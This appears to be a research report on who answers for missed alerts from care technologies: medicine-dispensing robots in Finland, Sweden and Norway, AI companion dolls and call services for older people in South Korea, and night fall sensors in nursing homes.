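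| System sends the alert | The network is down, a contact is wrong or the software has a fault | The nurse, at the daily check | Staff who set up the contact list, manufacturer for the software | Care provider and manufacturer | Whoever skipped a test or check they should have made | Manufacturer or care provider |
| Carer responds | The carer is busy or misses the call | The nurse, at the daily check | Carer on duty, manager who staffs the shift | Carer and manager | The manager, if nobody was free, or a carer who ignored the alert | Care provider |

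When a prescription changes in Päijät-Häme, the general advice is to wait for the next refill before changing the dose, to limit errors. The old dose can therefore stay in the robot for days unless someone decides that the change is urgent.

The third link raises the hardest question, because Mr Lind got the robot partly for his forgetfulness. SKR's *Läkemedelsautomater* (2024), legal guidance from Sweden's association of municipalities and regions, concludes that staff hand over the medicine when they load the robot. They must check the patient's identity and the medicine at that point, up to 14 days before the patient takes the last dose. After that, the patient is responsible for taking the tablets, and the robot counts as a digital aid. SKR acknowledges that the moment of handover is not obvious and has been debated. This is the association's own interpretation, and it is not based on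 a court ruling.

The reading is easier to defend than it sounds, because staff may lend someone a robot only after judging that the person can take tablets from it unaided. They must also train the patient and keep following up. If they are still unsure, they can add a video call at each dose with the patient's consent. It is therefore Mr Lind's task to take his tablets and the nurse's to judge whether he still can. Once the alert reaches the carer's phone, the carer has a task too, regardless of when handover legally occurs.

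Not all municipalities follow SKR's reading. *Rutin gällande läkemedelsautomat* (2024), a routine issued two months later by Sundsvalls kommun in the north, requires the doctor to accept the arrangement and write a self-care certificate, because the nurse no longer oversees the last step. SKR says swallowing tablets needs no such decision. SKR adds that some municipalities do not want robots at all, because they would take on patients who they think belong with the regional health service. In practice, these municipalities then have to send carers to those patients' homes to give the tablets by hand.

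### An alert that stopped at the first phone

In August 2019, the software that passes alerts from Evondos' medicine robots along a contact list failed in real use. Evondos described the fault to customers in its *Urgent Field Safety Notice* (2019), published on the Danish Medicines Agency's website. If an administrator added a person to the list without an e-mail address, the system texted the first contact and then stopped. If the first contact missed the text, no one else would learn that a client had not taken a dose or that the robot could not release one.

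In Sundsvall, unit managers and a digital care team draw up the contact list. Any of them could easily leave the e-mail field empty, because the alerts go out as texts and calls. They would have made the omission but could not reasonably have foreseen its effect, so blaming them would make them a moral crumple zone.

Evondos called the problem a software fault and did not blame them for it. It went through the lists itself, filled in the missing addresses with dummy ones and promised a correction by the end of September. Customers did not have to do anything. The company described the remaining risk as remote and mentioned no injured patient, but it did not say how many alerts had gone undelivered or for how long. A nurse's daily check, like the one in Växjö, could have caught an undelivered alert, but for some medicines, finding it the next morning would be too late.

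### What the Norwegian nurses learned about silence

In *Care relationships at stake*, Nakrem, Solbjør and colleagues (2018) studied early pilots in five Norwegian municipalities, each with three to 20 users. Between March 2014 and January 2015 they interviewed 21 people, mostly nurses, other care staff and managers, plus three pharmacists, a family doctor and a nurse who worked for a supplier. In four municipalities, nurses filled a carousel with loose tablets every week, doing the first step in place of a pharmacy. The fifth used rolls that a pharmaceutical company had packed.

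All the devices could alert home care or relatives when a client missed a dose, usually by mobile phone. Aarhus municipality in Denmark describes a similar arrangement in DokkX's *Dosell*, with alerts going to both relatives and staff. Relatives who receive these alerts have a task that no rota covers.

One client with dementia could not cope with the dispenser and unplugged it. The nurse assistant who described the case said staff should have introduced the device earlier, before the client's dementia had progressed so far, and did not blame the client or the device. Other interviewees thought that technical problems were typically due to user error. These views are hard to reconcile, because unplugging the dispenser is the client's error only if staff could reasonably have expected her to leave it plugged in.

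Växjö kommun now has a procedure for when a robot is unplugged, which leaves it with about 24 hours of battery. Staff phone the client and ask them to plug it back in, and if they cannot reach the client, they plan a visit within the next day. A phone call may not help someone who unplugged the robot because it frightened or confused them, so those clients will often need a visit.

One Norwegian nurse warned colleagues not to use an alert system's silence as an excuse for doing nothing, because "one day it will suddenly fail". The battery might run down without anyone noticing, for instance. Silence can mean that the client has taken the dose or that the robot has stopped working. Newer systems send an alert when the robot loses its power or network connection, but they still send none when a client takes out the bag and leaves it on the table.

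Human checks can miss things too. Another nurse described a woman with poorly controlled diabetes who used an ordinary pill box, which staff replaced once a week. They kept finding three or four doses still in it, and talking to her about it several times had not helped. The nurse hoped a dispenser would help, since it could show a missed dose the same day.

False alarms can also reveal something private. One woman had agreed to take her morning dose between eight and nine, and the alert went off several days in a row. Her nurse worked out that she slept late and had been embarrassed to say so. The staff saw such insights as useful for adjusting care, and Nakrem and colleagues were surprised that the staff saw no ethical problem in them.

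The interviews probably overrepresent enthusiasm for the devices, because managers recruited some of the participants, the municipalities had a special interest in technology, and no clients took part. This makes the nurse's warning more credible, since it came from a group with reason to like the devices.

### Who is fit to use a robot

In 2021, Turjamaa and colleagues held 12 focus groups with 62 home care workers, most of them practical nurses, in a rural part of eastern Finland. The service had about 800 staff and 1,500 clients, and gave 110 of those clients a robot that year. The workers liked the robots because they no longer had to be in several homes at the same hour. Before the robots, one worker had been "constantly afraid" that clients with memory disorders were taking medicines at the wrong time.

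The workers attributed much of their confidence to the support they had. Technicians were available by phone around the clock, and each team had one trained member who taught the others. The workers saw the phone line as a matter of medication safety, because a carer alone in a client's home has no colleague to ask. Robots still broke down sometimes and disrupted the day's visits, and the workers wondered whether the service should keep a spare. They also wanted more trained users, and experts they could reach during holidays.

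Swedish staff can have less support when a robot fails. The manufacturer's support line for Växjö kommun is open on weekdays from 8:00 to 20:00, and the one for Sundsvalls kommun from 8:00 to 23:00. If a robot in Växjö jams on a Saturday night, the night patrol has to fix it or hand out the dose without the manufacturer's help. Municipalities provide some support themselves. Söderköpings kommun's *Rutin läkemedelsautomat* gives night staff a limited login so that they can see alerts, and Hjo kommun's *Rutin läkemedelsautomater* makes managers responsible for setting aside time for training.

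Without that kind of planning, carers have to improvise. Van der Zijpp, Cardiff and colleagues (2022) collected 14 Dutch cases in *Successful healthcare technology requires person-centred relationships and contexts*. In one, several carers visited the same man. Each operated the dispenser in her own way, and they seemed unsure who was responsible for what or whom to contact about faults. The man and his girlfriend gradually stopped operating it themselves.

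The Finnish workers also had to judge which clients could use a robot. A client had to be able to learn how it worked, take tablets independently and remember to take them. The last condition seems to rule out the people who need reminding most. According to SKR, suitable clients fall between people with good memory and hand function, who do not need a robot, and people with very poor memory or hand function, who cannot manage one. Someone with dementia will eventually become unable to manage the robot, so the first assessment goes out of date.

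A missed dose needs a response that evening, and it is also evidence about whether the client should keep the robot. The two Swedish routines treat this evidence differently. In Sundsvall, a carer who learns that a client has missed a dose contacts the nurse responsible for that client, who has the final say on whether the client can have a robot. In Växjö, a carer who reaches the client by phone can deal with the missed dose by giving a reminder. Växjö kommun's *Evondos* (2023), a list of duties, makes the nurse responsible for spotting patterns in the system. The Växjö routine saves the nurse a lot of calls, but it relies on someone looking back over weeks of alerts that colleagues have already closed.

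A nurse who decides that a client has become too forgetful to use the robot must find carers to make the visits it had replaced. The Norwegian interviewees described strong pressure from national and local authorities to save time. So a nurse who left a robot in place too long would probably share the blame with the managers who could not spare carers for the visits.

### Saved visits and failed deliveries

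The robots save staff time. IHE (2021), a Swedish health economics report, surveyed four municipalities where 229 people had robots and estimated that each robot freed 45 minutes of staff time a day. The estimate falls to 28 minutes if staff would have been in the home anyway for some of those doses. In Päijät-Häme, a robot could cut a client's visits from as many as 60 a month to two, though it usually replaced only some of them.

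The total workload in Päijät-Häme did not fall, because the number of clients kept growing, and the visits that remained were the difficult ones. Staff could deal with most alerts by phone, but they had to drive out to some. They also had to teach clients to use the robot. The work schedule set aside no time for either the driving or the teaching. Clients unplugged robots, or turned them upside down and mixed up the medicines. Rolls got stuck, and staff sometimes loaded them wrongly. These findings come from interviews with nine employees and two people from suppliers, so they are better evidence of what kinds of problem occur than of how often they occur.

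The best source on failure rates is a small pilot by Rantanen and colleagues in the Finnish city of Espoo in 2013–14. In a nursing home with 17 users, the robot failed to deliver the bag of medicine for 27 of 1,371 reminders (1.97%). After improvements, 27 people used it at home, where it failed for 15 of 2,090 reminders (0.72%), or about once per robot every seven weeks.

Even this low failure rate would mean frequent failures in a service with hundreds of robots. The Finnish service that dispensed 21,518 doses in June 2025 would have had about 155 failures that month, or five a day. The current machines may well be more reliable than the 2014 version, but a large service should still expect failures every week and needs someone free to deal with them.

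In the pilot, whenever the robot failed to deliver a medicine, an investigator on duty gave it to the patient within one to two hours. Investigators also monitored the dosing times remotely and were in touch with the care organisation, typically every day. The nurses reported no dangerous situations in the nursing home. This is good evidence that the robot is safe when an attentive person is ready to step in, but weaker evidence for a robot whose alerts go to a carer with a full round of visits.

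Futurescot's company profile *Evondos Group* repeats the manufacturer's claim of "proven 99% adherence". In the pilot, clients at home took the bag out on time for 98.7% of reminders, but this figure doesn't show whether they then took the medicine, which is what adherence means. Nurses had also chosen clients they judged committed to their treatment, so the result would probably be worse among all home care clients.

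People giving out medicines by hand also make mistakes. Before the pilot, 18% of the participants living at home said they missed doses at least twice a week. Pohde's *Turvallisen lääkehoidon toteutuminen kotihoidossa* (2025), an audit of home care in a Finnish region, found that omissions stood out among the errors in giving medicines to older people and were most common in services delivered at home. For a suitable client, a robot with a working alert chain is probably safer than a rushed carer, but nobody seems to have shown this directly. Turjamaa and colleagues call for research on whether the robots affect the number of medication incidents.

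### Incidents and who answered for them

We found only one notice of a dispenser incident published by a Nordic authority, the 2019 Evondos notice, and no ruling that held a person or organisation accountable for harm involving a dispenser. There may be others, particularly in Norway, and unpublished reports could exist anywhere.

Reporting rules help to explain why so few failures are reported. According to SKR, a Swedish health care provider must investigate any adverse event or near miss with a medical device, but it has to notify the Medical Products Agency only of faults that led or could lead to death or serious harm. If a carer arrives 40 minutes late with a blood pressure tablet, the agency is unlikely to hear of it. The duty to investigate and report does not apply when municipalities supply robots as a social service, which they can do for people who manage their own medicines.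 SKR accepts that this makes unsafe use more likely. People who buy or rent a dispenser privately, alone or with relatives, handle faults and alerts themselves.

A Finnish decision about a related service suggests that an authority might look first to the municipality when a dispensing robot fails. In 2013 the Parliamentary Ombudsman, who oversees the legality of official conduct, ruled on a complaint about municipalities that had pharmacies pack medicines for home care clients. *Läkemedelsdispensering som ordnas av kommuner*, the health ministry's account of the case, states that dispensing is part of the municipality's statutory duty and that the municipality may choose how to carry it out. If the municipality keeps this duty when a pharmacy packs the medicines, it presumably also keeps it when it uses a robot.

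The other decision concerns a care alarm service, which answers calls for help from people at home. A client died after waiting a long time for help, and the police concluded that the cause was disease. The Deputy-Ombudsman found it particularly reprehensible that nobody had ensured the service was properly organised, even though supervisory authorities had been monitoring it for a long time (Parliamentary Ombudsman of Finland, *Deputy-Ombudsman criticises serious shortcomings in the care alarm service*). The Deputy-Ombudsman also examined how the national supervisor, Valvira, had done its job. An authority that took the same approach to an unanswered dispenser alert would ask whether the service had anyone free to go, as well as what the carer with the phone had done.

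## Talking dolls that watch over people living alone in South Korea

Hyodol is a talking cloth doll, about 50 cm tall, that South Korean local governments give or lend to older people who live alone. Its maker, also called Hyodol, wants it to keep the person company all day and alert others when something is wrong. This job is vaguer than that of a medicine-dispensing robot, which replaces a visit at a set hour.

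The Hyodol doll looks and talks like a seven-year-old grandchild. It reminds its user to take medicine, eat and go outside, and it plays songs, quizzes and exercise routines. Sensors in its head, ears, hands and body detect touch. In 2021 it had 7,000 prepared conversation scenarios, according to Asia Economy's *AI Companion Robot Hyodol Caring for Elderly Living Alone*. The Star's *In ageing South Korea, AI dolls care for the elderly* reports that the doll now converses through ChatGPT, alongside scripts that Kim Ji-hee, the company's head, developed from interviews with older people.

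Every day the doll also asks about sleep, meals, mood, pain and medicine. Relatives and welfare workers can see the answers in an app, so a worker can check on many clients without leaving the office.

### Who buys the dolls and who watches them

The company said about 14,500 dolls were in use in South Korea in June 2026. Individuals own some, local governments rent out others, and nursing homes also have some. The Segye Ilbo newspaper article *7살 손주 ‘효돌이’로 돌봄 주고받는 쌍방향 소통* (구, 2026) reports that 185 local governments use the doll but gives a total of only about 500, which would be fewer than three each. Kim Ji-hee told a Seoul National University symposium in December 2025 that more than 13,000 people were using one, according to the summary in SNU AIHC's *초고령사회 AI4AIP 생태계 구축* (2026). The figure of 500 is probably a mistake or a narrower count, though both larger figures come from the company.

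One of Hyodol's competitors, a doll called Chorong, is in use in 124 local governments, according to 구 (2026) in *‘말벗 AI’에 의존하는 노인들*.

Typically a municipality pays for the doll, which costs $1,800 according to Firstpost, and a local welfare centre delivers it, explains it and monitors the app. In one part of South Chungcheong province, a public health centre worker manages the Chorong dolls. Local governments run most of these programmes, according to the Korea Herald report *Can AI robots replace family?* (2026), although the health ministry is preparing a national scheme. For now, each local government can largely decide what its workers must do when an alert arrives.

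### From the doll to a person

Suppose that Mrs Han, an invented user aged 81, falls in her bathroom at seven on a Friday evening while the doll is on the sofa. Published descriptions give four ways in which someone might find out:

- She can hold the doll's hand for more than three seconds, which sends a message to the phone of a relative or the official in charge. Smart City Korea's *Delivered AI companion robot (Hyodol) to households living alone in Jangam-dong, Uijeongbu-si* describes this arrangement in one district during the Covid-19 pandemic.
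- She can shout "save me". The company said in December 2025 that this connects the user at once to 119, the emergency number, or to a care team.
- A radar sensor can detect the fall. The dolls notify family members when their sensors detect an emergency, according to Semafor's *ChatGPT-powered dolls are becoming caregivers in South Korea* (2025).
- If the doll detects no movement for 24 hours, it notifies a "Hyodol control tower", as Aju Daily reported in 2023.

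These descriptions come from different years, so a particular doll may not offer all four. Mrs Han cannot reach the doll's hand. Shouting helps only if the microphone picks up her voice through the bathroom door, and the radar helps only if it covers the bathroom. If neither works, the control tower receives its first notice at seven on Saturday evening. If it passes the message to an official who works only on weekdays, Mrs Han could lie on the floor until nine on Monday morning, 62 hours after her fall.

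Neither the company's presentation nor the Uijeongbu announcement specifies when someone is on duty, how fast that person must respond, or whom to contact next if a relative does not answer. Contracts between municipalities and the company may settle these points, but they do not seem to be public. The recipient of an alert also varies and may be a relative, an official, a care team or the company.

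Users could also send an emergency message by accident, because holding the doll's hand for four seconds triggers one. The doll asks users to hold its hand as a sign of affection, and an older version made this request after they took their medicine. Relatives who get many false alarms will probably start to ignore them.

Some signs of trouble may never become alerts. Users consent to share recordings about sleep, mood, meals and pain with their welfare workers, while the company keeps other voice recordings to train the chatbot, Kim Ji-hee told AFP in an article carried by The Star. If Mrs Han tells the doll in ordinary conversation that she has stopped eating, the company may hold that recording while nobody is assigned to act on it. Unless the software flags such remarks for a person to read, this would be what Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call an active responsibility gap.

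### How a state service covers nights and weekends

South Korea has a separate emergency service for older and disabled people at home, and its rules are much more explicit. The service installs a call button, a fire detector, and sensors that detect movement and people going in or out, connected to a base unit that reports emergencies to 119. *2026년 독거노인 장애인 응급안전안심서비스 사업안내* (2026), the official guide to the service, assigns duties to everyone from the health ministry to the contractor that repairs the equipment.

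During the day, a worker at a local centre responds to emergencies. From 18:00 to 09:00 and on holidays, a central monitoring centre responds first. Its staff try calling at least two of the client's devices (mobile phone, landline and base unit). If the emergency is real, they check with 119 that help is on its way and phone the client again one to two hours later. The local worker closes the case on the next working day. Each centre must keep an emergency contact list for problems that someone must handle in person.

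If Mrs Han had pressed this service's button on Friday evening, it would have been someone's job to ring her that night. She would have been much less protected if she couldn't press it. On holidays, the monitoring centre checks on inactive clients only if they are on a list for extra attention. Other unconscious clients might have to wait for the local worker, as they might with the doll.

The guide excludes people who already use a similar service that automatically reports emergencies to 119. The rule does not mention talking dolls, but if a municipality counts the doll as a similar service, accepting one could make an older person ineligible for a service with staff on duty at night. Municipalities should decide this before they hand out a doll, because a user is unlikely to think of asking.

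### What the Hyodol studies measured

Researchers have studied how people use the doll and how they feel afterwards, but neither of the two main studies was about responsibility.

Yoo, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Older Adults' Use of a Socially Assistive Robot*, analysed the usage logs of 64 people over their first 60 days with a Hyodol. The logs are from 2017 to 2019, before the doll had a language model. The team grouped people by how their use changed over time. For 51 of the 64, interaction with the doll, such as stroking it or holding its hand, fell sharply within the first 21 days. For 49, use of songs, quizzes and similar content dropped sharply after five days and stayed very low.

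Silence from a doll is therefore as ambiguous to a welfare worker as silence from a dispensing robot, because the owner may just have lost interest. Today's doll may hold people's interest better. The company reports daily use of over 93% in a project in South Jeolla province, but the symposium summary does not define daily use.

The study began with 80 users and excluded those who lacked usage data because their sensors had failed, as well as those who had not completed the surveys. It also admitted only people without noticeable sight or hearing problems. These were sensible choices for a study of usage patterns. For a study of responsibility, the failed sensors would have been the most interesting cases, because they could show whether anyone noticed that a doll had stopped sending data.

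A larger study by Jung, Kim and colleagues (2025), *Socially Assistive Robot Hyodol for Depressive Symptoms of Community-Dwelling Older Adults*, followed 278 people in rural and medically underserved areas for about six months. Their average age was 80.7, and 93.1% lived alone. The average score on a 15-point depression scale fell from 6.69 to 5.05, and the number of people at high risk, with scores of 10 or more, fell from 92 to 51. Loneliness fell slightly, from 44.0 to 41.3 on a scale from 20 to 80, and people reported taking their medicine somewhat more reliably.

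It is hard to tell how much of this improvement came from the doll because the study had no control group, and participants also received home care visits and video interviews about their mood. The first survey took place between December and March and the second between July and November, so the change of season may have contributed. The team selected people who already had a doll and wanted mental health care. Hyodol supported the research project, although Jung and colleagues state that this did not influence the results.

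The 21 people who most often started a conversation with the doll improved by 4.74 points, compared with 1.03 points for the 22 who did so least often. Talking may have helped them, or people who were recovering may have felt more like talking. Scores did not change significantly among the 14 participants whom clinicians had diagnosed with significant depressive symptoms. Jung and colleagues suggest that people with more severe depression may need other treatment as well.

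Neither study counted alerts, measured how quickly anyone responded, or looked for emergencies that everyone had missed. The results therefore provide some evidence that the doll cheers people up, but very little about whether it keeps them safe.

### A speaker with a health centre behind it

A programme in rural Pyeongchang County comes closer to the question of who responds. Jang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Voice-Based Remote Care Program for Vulnerable Older Adults in a Rural Community*, gave 100 people a smart speaker for six months and tied it to the county's public health centre. Of these, 96 completed the programme. Its planners assigned each kind of signal to someone:

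| Signal | Who responds | When |
|---|---|---|
| The person says "Help me" | A control centre run by a private security company, which can send emergency services | At any hour |
| The person has not answered the speaker's daily questions for three days | Health centre staff, who phone the person or a caregiver | On working days |
| An automated phone call suggests that the person's health is getting worse | Health centre staff, who advise a visit to the centre or another clinic | At a monthly review |

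Participants could change the three-day limit. Health centre staff installed the speakers and helped with technical problems, so they were responsible for much of the hidden work from the start.

The "Help me" function went off three times in six months, each time a false alarm because the device had misrecognised speech. The programme recorded no real emergency. One participant died during the study, but the paper does not give the circumstances. The trial shows that a health centre can run such a system, but it could not show how well the system works in an emergency. The trial also left out many of the people who would be hardest to reach by voice. Of the 556 people the team identified, it excluded 128 for hearing loss and 59 for cognitive impairment, and another 250 refused to take part.

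The written rules still allow a long delay. Suppose Mrs Han answers the speaker on Tuesday morning, falls at noon and cannot call out. She misses the questions on Wednesday, Thursday and Friday. If the system flags her case after the health centre has closed for the weekend, staff will phone her on Monday morning, nearly six days after the fall. In principle, Hyodol's 24-hour limit is better for an inactive person, provided that someone reads the message.

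The trial mainly aimed to reduce the burden on caregivers, who were mostly relatives. Their average burden score fell only from 17.1 to 16.2 on an 88-point scale, which was not statistically significant. Depression and anxiety fell among the older people, but this study had no control group either.

Other programmes have similar features. On the island of Jeju, speakers recognise cries for help and connect the person to 119, and a separate system makes check-in calls, according to Smart City Korea (2024).

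### CareCall and the people who do not pick up

CareCall, run by the internet company Naver, uses the telephone because older people already know how to answer one. A local institution registers the people it wants to check on. The system calls them, talks with them using a language model and sends the institution a report. In *Using AI tele-companion Service for the single-person*, Kim, Ok and colleagues proposed such calls for people living alone in Seoul, with an immediate link to city agencies if a problem came up.

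A Naver manager told the December symposium that CareCall began in a district of Busan in 2021 and had served 40,000 people through 150 institutions by 2025. The automated calls reached 90% of people, and follow-up by an operations centre raised this to 96%. The centre therefore reached six in ten of those the automated calls had missed, which is a good reason to have people follow up on the automated calls.

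If all 40,000 people received one call each, the 4% who did not answer would be 1,600 people. Most of them are probably out or asleep, but anyone who has collapsed is likely to be among them. The symposium summary does not specify who must go to their homes, or how soon. Naver's figures show how often calls get through, but a study of responsibility would have to track what happens after a call goes unanswered.

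The state emergency service is also starting to use automated calls. For clients with its newest equipment, these calls can replace most of a worker's routine phone checks, as long as the worker phones the client at least once a year. If an automated call fails after an emergency signal, the worker must check on the client in person or by phone. Visits continue, usually every six months, or every three months for clients at higher risk.

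### Whether a named team changes who answers

Naming a team makes task responsibility and accountability much clearer. In Pyeongchang, the health centre has the task of phoning anyone who has been silent for three days, and has to explain why if it does not call. When a doll messages a daughter, a welfare centre and the company, all three can say they thought someone else was watching.

If Mrs Han lies on the floor from Tuesday to Monday and the health centre phones her promptly on Monday, its staff have followed the rules, and the blame should go to whoever decided that three days of silence was acceptable and that nobody needed to check at weekends. A clear assignment of responsibility helps in placing blame too, because it puts that decision on record. Under an informal arrangement, it may be impossible to find anyone who made it.

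Named workers can also become a moral crumple zone. The local workers in the state emergency service are usually on fixed-term contracts, and their basic pay is 2,156,880 won a month, the 2026 minimum wage. They check on clients, look after the equipment and finish the cases that came in overnight. Municipalities can discipline them for neglecting safety checks. If a client dies after a missed alert, the worker's name will be on the file, while the people who set the caseload will be harder to identify. The guide offers some protection by requiring workers to have insurance against negligence claims, paid for from the centre's operating budget, and by requiring municipalities to supervise the centres and report deaths and accidents to higher authorities.

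### Contact, maintenance and family visits

The best argument for the dolls is that many of their users would otherwise have nobody. South Korea recorded more than 3,920 "lonely deaths" in 2024, in which people died alone and were not found for some time. For someone who sees a welfare worker every few weeks, an alert that an official reads on Monday is still a great improvement. The company says that some users received hospital treatment after the doll screened them for depression. It is plausible but unproven that the dolls help people get found sooner, because none of the studies compared how soon people with and without a doll got help.

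Users speak warmly of the doll. Kim Choong-ki, a man in his sixties in Seoul, told the Korea Herald that its nagging annoyed him at first, but that he now gets up earlier and goes out for walks. Jung and Kim (2026), in *AI Robots and Dolls for Elderly Care*, interviewed seven people who had lived with the doll for over five months and found that its affectionate language helped them feel less isolated. These people kept the doll, so they are likely to be among its happiest users.

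In a Rest of World article quoted in Slap My Bot's *Bury me with my Hyodol*, care workers in Seoul's Guro district call the dolls their eyes and ears. They say maintaining the dolls adds to their workload but is worth the effort.

Maintenance also affects safety. Kim Choong-ki said he "felt so empty" when his doll was once away for a month for repair, and he presumably lost its monitoring too. The state emergency service requires its contractor to install a spare when a base unit or fire detector is being repaired. Municipalities could require the same of doll suppliers, or at least arrange extra phone calls until the doll comes back. A similar problem arises when a project ends. Participants at the Seoul symposium said that many people stop using a service when a free trial becomes a paid one. Jin Deok-soon, who had a Hyodol for a three-month trial, could not bear to return it.

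Oh Sun-hwa, a nurse who has seen the doll ease depression, worries that relatives may visit less if they feel that a device is looking after their parents. In a September 2026 survey about care robots in general, 29.8% of the 104 respondents, all aged 65 and over, worried that fewer people would come to see them, according to The Korea Daily's *Care Robots* (2026). More of them worried that the robots would be difficult to use.

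Users can also withdraw from other people. Yoon Jae-duk, who has a talking robot called Dasom, told the Korea Herald that when he is at senior centres, he wants to go home quickly and talk to it. In Ma and Van Trieste's *S. Korea Turns to AI Dolls To Keep Older People Company*, Bang Chun-ja, whose daughter lives far away, says her Hyodol is better than her daughter because it is right next to her. Her daughter was already distant before the doll arrived, so it would be unfair to blame the doll for that.

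Only the Pyeongchang trial measured anything related to this worry. After six months, caregivers felt less strongly that their relative expected to depend on them alone. This may be a healthy relief for tired caregivers, or it may be the first step towards visiting less often. The trial did not count visits, so its results cannot show which.

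## Night monitoring sensors and missed falls in nursing homes

At night, two carers in a nursing home may be looking after 50 people, and most of the alerts they answer will not involve a fall. This can make it hard to respond to every alert within minutes, even with staff in the building. Sensors are also busiest when the fewest staff are on duty. *Implementation and experience of an innovative smart patient care system* reports that hospital falls commonly happen in the patient's room between 5 pm and 7 am, and that many involve getting in or out of bed.

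### What the sensors detect

The simplest device is a pressure mat on the floor beside the bed. Eichenbrenner, Glaser and colleagues (2026), in *Falls and Nursing Workload in Hospitalized Older Adults With Delirium*, tested one on a Swiss hospital ward. The mat measures 110 by 70 cm and sends a warning when about 10 kg presses on it. By then the person is usually standing, and the mat misses anyone who gets out on the other side.

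Bed sensors lie in or under the mattress. Some detect only when the person's weight leaves the bed, while others detect movement, heartbeat and breathing. A motion-sensing mattress can send its first alert when someone sits up, which gives a nurse more time to reach them.

The Swiss ward compared its mat with a ceiling-mounted radar sensor that looks like a smoke detector. Software analyses the radar signal to distinguish getting up from ordinary movement in bed. A separate module detects falls anywhere in the room except the bathroom, and neither module records video.

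Most of these devices detect that someone is getting up, and a carer then has to arrive before the person falls. Near-miss cases from Japan's Association for Technical Aids show two ways this can fail. In one case, somebody moved a sensor mat and forgot to put it back, so it did not detect a resident who needed help to leave the bed. In another, a resident nearly fell while stepping over the mat to reach the toilet without alerting staff.

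In a third case, a sensor that monitors heartbeat and breathing showed "out of bed" for a resident whom staff could see in bed from the doorway. They assumed the reading was an error and did not go in. But this kind of sensor can also show "out of bed" when it detects no heartbeat or breathing, so the resident might have been dead. The home had no rule for how staff should respond to such a reading.

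### Missed falls and false alarms

Someone has to decide how much movement triggers an alert. A low threshold gives the carer time to reach the room, but many alerts will be about a person turning over. Raising it reduces these false alarms, but the person may be on the floor before the carer's phone rings. A better sensor can reduce both false alarms and late alerts, though with any given sensor, reducing one usually increases the other.

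In a hypothetical home, two carers work a nine-hour night shift and each of the 50 residents has a sensor. The median patient in the Swiss trial set off two warnings a night, and at that rate the home would have 100. *The Effectiveness of a Wireless Modular Bed Absence Sensor Device*, a study on another hospital ward, reports a nuisance alarm rate of 32%. If that rate applied here, 32 of the warnings would be false and 68 would come from residents who were getting up. Swiss nurses spent about three minutes in the room per warning, so answering all 100 would take about five of the carers' combined 18 hours.

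Warnings can overlap. If they arrive at random, about one in eight will come while both carers are still dealing with earlier ones. If only one carer is working, more than half will come while that carer is busy with earlier warnings. These estimates leave out the other work carers do at night, such as changing and turning residents.

Suppose the manager now makes the sensors wait a few seconds longer before sending a warning. This halves the false alarms to 16 and saves 48 minutes, but carers arrive too late for one in 20 of the residents who are getting up, so three residents a night walk without help. Whether that is acceptable depends on who they are and how likely they are to fall, so the choice should not be left to a factory setting.

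Actual alarm counts vary widely. Patients with delirium are restless, and some in the Swiss trial set off dozens of alarms a day. On the other ward, the sensors sounded only 0.3 times per patient per day, a rate that would produce 15 alarms a day in the hypothetical home.

False alarms also affect how carers respond to real ones. The Swiss ward had about 19,400 warnings and 29 falls connected with getting out of bed, or one fall for every 670 warnings. Many of the other warnings were probably useful because a nurse arrived in time, but nurses cannot see the falls they have prevented. After hundreds of harmless warnings, staff may respond more slowly or stop responding, which researchers call alarm fatigue. In the systematic review *Alarming and/or Alerting Device Effectiveness in Reducing Falls in Long-Term Care*, alarm fatigue was the second most common problem in the literature, after alarms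 not working as the only measure against falls. Alarms can also disrupt residents' sleep. Nurses interviewed for *Nurses' experiences of using falls alarms in subacute care* complained that the noise disturbed the patient and everyone else on the ward.

It is uncertain whether the sensors prevent falls. In the Swiss trial, rooms with radar had 11.5 bed-exit falls per 1,000 patient days, compared with 22.6 in rooms with mats. The researchers checked possible falls against thermal camera recordings, which is more reliable than counting incident reports. But they did not randomise patients, and the ward had helped develop the radar. The radar is probably better than the mat, but no group went without a sensor, so the trial cannot show that either is better than no sensor. An earlier randomised trial by Shorr and colleagues, cited in the bed-absence study, found that using more bed alarms in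 hospital units had no significant effect on falls.

*Nocturnal digital surveillance in aged populations*, another systematic review, found two studies that measured effects on health. Neither found a difference in injuries or dangerous events between digital monitoring and the alternatives, which included checks by staff. This is mildly encouraging for a home that wants to replace some of its night rounds, although two studies are limited evidence.

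### Keeping the sensors working in Norway

Two studies follow a Norwegian project in which nursing homes monitored residents with dementia who wandered at night. *Exploring resistance to implementation of welfare technology in municipal healthcare services* (Nilsen, Dugstad and colleagues, 2016) covers the first two years in five municipalities, where some home care services also took part. *Towards successful digital transformation through co-creation* (Dugstad and colleagues, 2019) covers the full four years and eight municipalities. Sensors on doors and beds texted the night staff when a resident got up.

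At first the system gave false alarms and failed to sound some real ones. The most persistent cause was the municipalities' own computer and mobile networks. IT departments ran updates at night, when most of their users were at home. During one update, a carer could not log in to turn off the alarms, so they kept sounding. Other updates stopped alarms from reaching the staff. Most municipalities offered IT support only during the day on weekdays, so when the system failed at night, the carers on duty had to find a solution themselves and reorganise the residents' care.

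Other people disabled the sensors without knowing it. Cleaners unplugged them, and day staff turned motion detectors to the wall or moved residents who needed monitoring into rooms without sensors. Managers had seen the project as a small one for the night shift, so at first they did not train the day shift. Seven of the eight municipalities had not assessed the risks to patients beforehand, which was another active responsibility gap.

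Local project managers and "superusers" (night carers and senior nurses with extra training) did most of the repair work, while senior managers did little. Project managers rewrote the manuals in plainer language and reported faults to the suppliers every day. Superusers checked cables and sorted out phones, and one described lying under beds to inspect a hose. Some of this hidden work was never included in a checklist. The municipalities also renegotiated their mobile contracts to give the sensors' text messages priority at night. The homes kept the old systems and routines running alongside the new system until it was stable.

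The most instructive repair was to change who chose the alarm settings. Each resident's main nurse originally chose them, but these nurses worked days and did not know what their residents did at night. The settings remained poor until night carers took over. The homes had given responsibility for the settings to the person with the most authority over the resident's care, who lacked the relevant knowledge.

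By the end, staff had stopped making routine rounds. They reported few false alarms, better sleep among residents and nobody leaving the building unnoticed. Some had come to think opening a sleeping person's door was more intrusive than a sensor, though one carer missed what she used to see and smell in the room. All eight municipalities were still using the system a year and a half later.

This study is good evidence of what breaks and who fixes it, but weaker evidence that residents were safer, because Dugstad and colleagues were partners in the project, did not interview residents or relatives, and did not count falls.

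### Japan's rule on night staff

Japan lets nursing homes with sensors employ fewer people at night. An early change applied to the bonus for having extra night staff. Homes where at least 15% of residents had monitoring devices could earn it with 0.9 of an extra worker instead of a whole one. The 2021 fee revision then lowered the minimum night staffing for conventional long-term nursing homes.

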